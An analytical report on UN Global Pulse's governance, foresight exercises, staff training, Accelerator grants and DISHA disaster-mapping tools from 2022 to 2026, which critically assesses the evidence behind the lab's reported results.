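Global Pulse's staff design each proposal with the partners that want the work. The secretariat checks it against the fund's criteria and either forwards it or asks for changes. The committee then considers it, along with any recommendation from the advisory group, and tries to reach a consensus. The chair must take the committee's position into account but makes the final decision. The chair also signs the request for money, and the trust fund office pays the UN organisation that will carry out the project. That organisation, not Global Pulse's director, is accountable for the spending.

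The director has no vote, but nobody else's vote binds the chair either. It matters more that the chair and the secretariat both belong to the Executive Office, so a proposal has to get past the Secretary-General's staff twice, and the director can neither approve it nor release the money. But every proposal needs the help of the unit's teams, and by deciding how those teams spend their time, the director can do a lot to determine which proposals reach the committee.

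Under these rules a director could favour some projects over others but could not change the unit's purpose, because its strategic direction also needed the committee's approval. The Executive Office therefore seems mainly responsible for the turn to foresight and UN reform. This inference rests on rules written after the turn, and a forceful director may have had more say in practice. The rules also cover only the money that goes through the fund. Donors also had some power, since they could reserve a contribution for one of the three levels or for one of the UN's pillars.

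The terms also list risks, each scored from 1 to 5 for likelihood and again for consequences, with the two scores multiplied together. A shortage of money and resistance to change inside UN bodies each score 12. The highest score, 15, is for the risk that Global Pulse, which had advised on the UN's AI principles only a year earlier, lacks the expertise to assess whether its own projects threaten human rights. The proposed remedy was to train staff and consult the UN's human rights office about the riskier projects.

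### How foresight works

Most of Global Pulse's earlier tools estimated what was happening or about to happen. Foresight is for situations where nobody can make a good estimate. The *UN Strategic Foresight Guide* (2023) contrasts it with forecasting, which uses historical data to make predictions. The guide came from the UN Futures Lab, the foresight network that Global Pulse was then setting up. People doing foresight look for changes that may not show up in official statistics for some time, and plan for several very different futures at once.

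A full exercise has four steps. Participants first scan for signals, which are small, concrete signs of change such as a new law or an unfamiliar kind of business. They group the signals into drivers, the larger forces that could alter the situation. They then combine the drivers into scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how things might look in 10 or 20 years. Finally, they test how well an actual plan would work in each scenario. The UN Development Programme did something like this for its 2022–2025 strategy, when it assessed how ready it was for different futures.

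Global Pulse also teaches the Futures Wheel, a tool for tracing consequences. Participants write a change in the middle of a page, put its direct effects in a ring around it, then add the effects of those effects in a second ring.

Womack and McKinsey give a fairly full account of one exercise, in Indonesia. The country has about 64 million micro, small and medium-sized businesses, which employ 97% of its workforce. Its planning ministry, Bappenas, was working on a national development plan for 2025 to 2045 and had to consider what unexpected shocks could do to these businesses. In 2022 Global Pulse trained its own Jakarta team and 12 ministry staff to scan for trends in Indonesia and the wider region. They collected political, economic and environmental indicators and identified five drivers:

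1. technology and new ways of doing business
2. emerging sectors and changing consumer tastes
3. sustainable international economic partnerships
4. the insecurity of gig work
5. climate change

They published the results as *The Future of MSMEs in Indonesia* and presented them to more than 100 people from government, universities, charities and other organisations. The Finnish team also ran workshops on the Futures Wheel and on building scenarios.

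The five drivers are sensible but not surprising, and most economists could have named climate change and new technology without a scan. The last step should make an exercise like this useful, but Womack and McKinsey don't describe any scenario it produced or any policy that did badly when tested against one.

An invented example shows what that step could have added. Suppose the ministry planned cheap loans for small shops, secured on their stock. In one scenario, most small traders sell through delivery platforms and keep no stock, so those who need the loans can't get them. Even if the ministry thought this future unlikely, it could notice that the scheme depends on shops keeping stock, and it might then accept a record of past sales as security too.

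The results Womack and McKinsey do report are modest. The project produced a reusable manual, the workshop participants felt confident enough to run their own scanning courses, and some ministry managers had begun to use foresight in their planning. The ministry had also promised to draw on the report for its 20-year plan, but had not yet done so when the annual report came out.

An exercise can also reveal what its participants believe, so it matters who takes part. In October 2022 Global Pulse held a three-day retreat on data sharing in Uganda, with more than 60 people from government, UN agencies, companies, universities and civil society. They imagined how cities, tourism and migration might look if organisations shared data better, then mapped the steps their own employers would have to take to make that happen. They also told the organisers that Ugandans tended not to trust those who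 collected their data. This was useful to know, although a survey of ordinary Ugandans would have been stronger evidence than the opinions of these professionals.

In Colombia, Global Pulse and the UN Population Fund worked with young Indigenous and Afro-Colombian leaders in Chocó and the Amazon, whom planners seldom consult. The organisers found that using the life cycle of a tree was the best way to get them to think 20 years ahead.

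### Training UN staff, and how to tell if it worked

Global Pulse had been trying out foresight since 2020 in a project funded by the Finnish foreign ministry. Global Pulse's summary of the project lists more than 70 countries it "engaged", which could mean anything from a national exercise to one person taking a course.

The training programme, Foresight for Systems Change, started in 2022 and reached about 300 UN staff in its first year, in a UN system that employs well over 100,000. Participants worked in small groups on real problems and then discussed how it had gone. Those in the first course ranged from trainees to directors, and they carried out 15 foresight experiments with Global Pulse. A second course was for the offices of the resident coordinators, who lead the UN's development work in each country. It drew people from more than 60 of these offices.

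Seventy percent of the participants in the first course said they would use foresight in their daily work. This measures intention, and people tend to be most enthusiastic at the end of a course. The trust fund's terms set a better measure, which is the share of trainees whose answers to a later survey show that they have used what they learned. But this still relies on people's own accounts, and someone can use foresight regularly without it improving their decisions.

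Forecasts are easier to check than scenarios. While Brazil's border with Venezuela was closed during the pandemic, Global Pulse and the refugee agency modelled how many people might cross once it reopened. The agency could later compare the estimates with the actual arrivals, though Womack and McKinsey give no figures for how close the estimates were. Scenarios can't fail in this way, because at most one of them comes true and a scenario can be useful even if it never happens, as with the loans.

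To test whether the exercises are worth the time, a ministry could keep a copy of its plan from before an exercise and list what it changed afterwards and why. If nothing changed, the exercise probably did little beyond teaching the method. Participants could also date each signal they collect, so that someone could check years later how many turned out to matter and whether a careful newspaper reader would have spotted them just as early.

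The training would have suited a randomized trial. Global Pulse had staff from more than 60 country offices to teach, so it could have drawn lots to decide which offices went first. Independent reviewers could then have compared the offices' next plans without knowing which offices had taken the course.

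## Foresight, scaling and UN reform, 2024 to 2026

By 2024 Global Pulse had a new purpose, a trust fund and a training programme, but the purpose came from the Secretary-General alone. That September, UN member states gave it some backing when they adopted the Pact for the Future, a set of commitments on global cooperation, at a summit in New York. Action 45 of the pact asked the UN system to build up the five skills of the Quintet of Change, according to the lab's annual report for 2024, *Innovating for a Future-Ready United Nations*. This helped the lab argue for its work, but didn't guarantee it a role, because the request was addressed to the whole UN system.

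The UN launched the UN80 reform initiative in 2025, its 80th year. *Scaling What Matters*, UN Global Pulse's annual report for 2025, describes the initiative's aim as making the UN more agile and better equipped "amid tightening resources". The lab presents UN80 as a continuation of UN 2.0, but in addition to its job of teaching new skills, it now had to show that those skills save time or money.

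The lab's stated role in UN80 is mostly advisory. It helped design a Technology Accelerator Programme, which is meant to spread useful technologies across the UN, and it is advising on a shared data pool for the UN system. The annual report does not mention any specific decision that this advice changed.

### Who speaks for the lab

A December 2025 copy of UN Global Pulse's team page lists 58 people. It names Ahmed El Saeed as head of the Asia-Pacific office, Martin Gordon Mubangizi as head of the Ugandan office, Tapio Vahtola as head of the Finnish office and Marketta Gland as head of programmes. Like the March 2026 copy, it lists no director. It also lists no head of the New York office. A July 2026 copy of the "About us" page doesn't name a director either. A senior official in the Executive Office could still hold the post without appearing on the team page.

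Specialists tend to speak for the lab in public. Aspen Digital's undated biography, *Katya Klinova*, describes Klinova as the lab's head of AI for social and humanitarian action, and she represented Global Pulse in a humanitarian debate at the UN's Economic and Social Council (Klinova, 2024). Talea von Lupin, the portfolio manager, answered questions about the lab's aims and funding in the UN MPTF Office's *Global Pulse* (2026). Ayaka Suzuki, director for strategic planning in the Executive Office, hosted the opening of UN 2.0 Week in 2026, but the UN Innovation Network's *Grand Opening* lists no Global Pulse title for her.

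### Helping tested projects grow

In 2018, Global Pulse conceded that few big data tools were operating at scale. Five years later, it examined the same problem across the UN in a report called *Scaling the Summit*. UN Global Pulse's *Scaling What Works* summarises the findings, which were that promising pilots often stalled because of gaps in business models, partnerships and organisations' readiness to adopt them. Funding rules were also too rigid for teams that needed to adjust a project as they learned.

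The lab responded with the Accelerator Programme, which the Finnish foreign ministry pays for. Teams from any UN body can apply if they have piloted their idea at least once and have evidence that it helped, according to UN Global Pulse's call for applications. Those selected attend a workshop, usually a week in Helsinki, on business models, partnerships and ways to measure results. Each team then writes a strategy for expanding its project. Reviewers choose the best two or three, and each winning team gets about $60,000 and mentoring to carry out its strategy.

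| Round | Applications | Teams | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | 70 | 7 | 3 |
| Late 2024 | 94 | 7 | 2 |
| 2025 | 153 (eligible only) | 8 | 3 |
| 2026 | 185 (eligible only) | 9 | 2 (planned) |

For the first three rounds together, UN Global Pulse reports 384 applications, 22 teams from 12 UN bodies, and eight grants worth $480,000. The separate rounds add up to only 317 applications. The difference may be ineligible applications, because UN Global Pulse counted only eligible ones in the 153 it announced for 2025.

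The lab also claims 4,325,282 "direct beneficiaries", which it calls an estimated range, although it is a single exact number. The total covers groups including farmers, migrants, students, health workers and UN staff, with no breakdown. Most of it may come from School Connect, a World Food Programme tool for reporting on school meals. UN Global Pulse says the tool supports deliveries to 3.6 million children in 25 countries. If the total includes those children, they make up more than four-fifths of it. School Connect only joined the Accelerator in 2025, and it had to have been piloted before it could apply.

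So the figure can serve as a rough estimate of how many people the 22 projects reach, but not of how many are better off because of the Accelerator. To estimate that, the lab would need to know how the projects would have done without it. It could get some idea by following up the teams that narrowly missed selection among the hundreds of applicants it rejected.

Results from single projects are more useful. Tobacco-Free Farms, a World Health Organization project in Kenya, reached about 15,000 tobacco farmers, and 9,927 of them switched to other crops. BioDAF, which uses fly larvae to turn waste into animal feed and fertiliser, raised its fertiliser output from 200 to 550 kg a month, according to UN Global Pulse's *Further, Faster*. It is still a very small operation. Neither result shows how much the Accelerator contributed.

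The participants also had complaints. Teams in the first round wanted more time, more individual advice and more examples from social and education projects. Teams in the second often had little funding, and sometimes worked as hard to win over their own organisations as to improve their projects. A week of training can help a team write a better business plan, but $60,000 does not last long, and the training doesn't change the funding rules that *Scaling the Summit* identified.

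After the first round, the lab decided to make clear that innovations need not be digital. Yet all nine teams chosen for 2026 use data, digital technology or AI, according to UN Global Pulse, and the lab also chose them for their fit with UN80. One team, from the UN Population Fund, has automated part of the foresight process with software that scans more than 1,000 sources in over 20 languages for early signs of change. The team says processing 20 such signals used to take two months, and it now processes more than 60 in ten hours. These figures don't measure the quality of the signals.

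### Finding damaged buildings

DISHA is the lab's main AI programme and the closest successor to the work Luengo-Oroz led. Its partners have included Google's philanthropic arm, the consultancy McKinsey, the World Food Programme and UNOSAT. Its first tool estimates how many buildings a disaster has damaged, and where:

1. UNOSAT obtains high-resolution satellite images of the area.
2. A Google Research model called Open Buildings outlines the buildings.
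3. The software marks those that look damaged.
4. UNOSAT's analysts check the results and interpret them. If the quality is good enough, UNOSAT publishes them through its usual channels.

In 2024 the partners tested the tool on nine recent disasters. They compared it with UNOSAT's fully manual analysis of the images, which often takes 10 to 14 days after a large disaster. With the tool, they produced a first assessment in a sixth of the time and covered seven times the area.

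The manual method is the right comparison, since it is what aid agencies would otherwise get. But the annual reports omit how many analysts took part and how many mistakes each method produced. It is also unclear whether analysts achieved both gains at once. If they covered seven times the area in a sixth of the time, they worked 42 times as fast. If they could achieve only one gain at a time, they worked six or seven times as fast, which is still well worth having.

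The lab's summaries also overstate the result. According to the introduction to the 2025 report, responders can identify "urgent needs" up to six times faster, but the test measured how long it took to assess buildings. A damage map can't show who needs insulin or whether a road is open, so aid workers still have to find that out. The measured time also excludes the wait for suitable images, which clouds can delay after a storm.

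In 2025, UNOSAT used the tool during six disasters. For Hurricane Melissa, it classified damage with about 80% accuracy, and UNOSAT published the results. This is the only published damage map from the six disasters that the 2025 report describes. In the other five, the tool supplied building outlines, which can take weeks to draw by hand, but poor images or the pattern of damage limited its use for full damage classification.

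The 80% figure, like the overall accuracy of PulseSatellite's flood maps, is hard to judge without knowing how much of the area was damaged. If 85 of every 100 buildings were intact, a program that labelled every building intact would be 85% accurate and find no damage. UNOSAT's analysts would catch such a large error. A useful benchmark would give the share of damaged buildings the tool found and the share of buildings it marked as damaged that were actually intact. The lab says it is working on publishing performance benchmarks. Its figure of 29.5 million people "impacted" counts everyone affected by the six disasters, whether or not the maps helped them.

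DISHA is now using the same building model to map refugee shelters and is due to cover about 60 settlements by mid-2026. Luengo-Oroz and his colleagues had earlier built PulseSatellite for the same job. According to the 2025 report, nobody has comprehensively mapped shelters worldwide for several years, which suggests that PulseSatellite never came into routine use on that scale.

### Following people by phone

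DISHA's second tool estimates where people go after a disaster in the Philippines. Globe Telecom, one of the country's largest phone companies, supplies anonymous, aggregated data on more than 50 million subscribers, about half of the country's mobile users. The data include the number of calls and messages, internet use and connections to each phone tower. Under an agreement from December 2024, Globe updates them every day, so the lab no longer has to negotiate for data during an emergency.

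The software flags cities and villages where the estimated population is unusually high or low, and analysts use the pattern to infer where people have probably gone. A separate model estimates how poor each municipality is. The lab trained it on census data and phone records, much as Global Pulse had once compared airtime purchases with household surveys. Aid agencies can then see which already poor places may have received many displaced people. They get the results on a dashboard and, during disasters, in short briefings.

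The lab used the tool in at least six disasters between July and November 2025, including two earthquakes and Super Typhoon Ragasa. The UN's humanitarian office, the World Food Programme, the UN Population Fund and Catholic Relief Services became active users. Staff at these agencies compare the estimates with other information. This check is important because a typhoon can knock out phone towers, and a town with no signal may look as if people have left it.

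The annual report does not compare the estimates with the number of people who turned up at evacuation centres, or describe any aid that went somewhere different because of the tool. It gives good evidence that agencies want the information, since they keep asking for it, but much less evidence about whether the information is right. The poverty estimates need particular care because Sekara and colleagues found that a similar model in Iraq got much worse within months.

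### How much of the work is foresight

The best-documented foresight project of 2025 was in Uganda, where the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) had led work on a national strategy for digital agriculture. Global Pulse ran four workshops with 15 to 20 managers and technical staff from FAO and the agriculture ministry. The participants tested each of the strategy's five pillars against several futures, which differed in government, funding, farmers' access to technology and how farming developed.

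The strategy had serious weaknesses. It relied on policy changes that can take ten years in Uganda, and its revenue plans assumed a stable economy. Some proposals had little to do with farmers' lives, and others would have complicated their work. The revised strategy avoids the slow policy changes where it can and starts from what farmers need.

This is better evidence than the lab had from Indonesia in 2022, because here the exercise changed the plan. It doesn't prove that scenarios were necessary, since an experienced Ugandan official could probably have pointed out the ten-year delays after one careful reading. The core group included no farmers, although its main conclusion was about farmers, and the lab doesn't say whether any of the 30 people who later reviewed the changes were farmers.

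Global Pulse also helped the UN's team in Uganda test its plan for 2026 to 2030 against possible futures, including one with reduced funding. The plan now has staff regularly review their assumptions. In Indonesia, 86 people attended a two-day workshop on rising sea levels and produced 13 recommendations, which are feeding into a government white paper. A project on the future of pollinators, with the Slovenian embassy in the Nordic countries, produced a card game that people had downloaded 200 times.

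Foresight is the main subject of three of the 18 project stories in the 2025 report, up from one of 13 the year before. The lab also labels each story with the skills it used: innovation appears on 14, data and foresight on ten each, digital on nine and behavioural science on three. The lab applies these labels loosely, since a single workshop can be enough for one, and they don't measure spending. On the team page, four of the 58 people had foresight in their titles, while 17 worked on DISHA or had titles in data, AI or software.

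Foresight is now common in the lab's projects, but it has not replaced the older work. The report opens with the Accelerator, followed by three stories about DISHA. Tomaz Logar, who is listed first on the PulseSatellite paper, is still on the team as a big data engineer.

Some of the UN's foresight work belongs to the UN Futures Lab, which Global Pulse helped set up. By December 2025 the two were appearing separately, and each sent its own speakers to an online event that month. *PSFN x APF*, the Association of Professional Futurists' notice for the event, credits the Futures Lab with promoting foresight across the UN and Global Pulse with strengthening the UN's ability to innovate.

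### Who checks the results

Most of these results come from Global Pulse or its partners, who have an interest in the projects looking good. Some of the measures are also very easy to meet. After a webinar on scaling, all survey respondents said they understood the subject better, but only 63% reported a moderate or significant improvement.

To its credit, the lab does record some failures. In two Ugandan cities it tried to collect tourism data through a digital tracker, but internet connections were poor and businesses didn't want to share figures they considered sensitive. The team switched to scanning the paper registers businesses already kept. The lab also went back to its second group of Accelerator teams a year later, and five people on its team page worked on monitoring and evaluation. UNOSAT provides a stronger check because it applies its own quality controls before publishing a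 damage map.

Von Lupin made a more general defence to the UN MPTF Office, saying that innovation is uncertain and comparing the trust fund to a venture capital fund, in which a few big successes justify the whole portfolio. This is a fair reason not to expect every project to work, but the lab still needs independent evaluations to tell its successes from its failures. A venture capitalist finds out which investments succeeded when someone buys the company, and the lab has no such test. DISHA would be a good place to start, because a reviewer could check its maps against ground surveys.

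### Tighter budgets and a new Secretary-General

Outside donors pay for much of the lab's work, which gives it some protection from cuts to the UN's own budget. Finland funds the Accelerator, Australia supports projects in Asia and the Pacific, and McKinsey works on DISHA for free. Von Lupin argues that the trust fund adds to this protection, since other donors can step in when one pulls back. But they don't have to, and few may want to if several governments are cutting aid at once. Finland would be especially hard to replace because it also pays for the lab's Helsinki office.

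Budget cuts could also hurt the lab by shrinking the agencies it serves. An agency that is losing staff may welcome a tool that saves time, but it has fewer people to test it and learn to use it. These staff shortages favour DISHA over a week-long workshop.

The lab itself shows small signs of tightening, though each may have another explanation. Its team page listed 58 names in December 2025 and 50 in March 2026, but six of the 58 were interns. UN Global Pulse promised three Accelerator grants for 2026 on its programme page, but the later announcement of the teams mentioned two.

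António Guterres is stepping down after ten years, and his successor takes office in January 2027. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, describe this as a critical moment for the global governance of AI. The change also matters in practice for Global Pulse, because it is the Secretary-General's lab and the Executive Office chairs the committee that approves its trust fund projects. Action 45, as the lab summarises it, calls on the UN to build certain skills but doesn't require a particular unit to teach them. A new Secretary-General could therefore keep the lab, shrink it or move its work to other UN bodies and still honour the pact. The damage assessment tool would probably survive a move best, since UNOSAT's analysts already use it.
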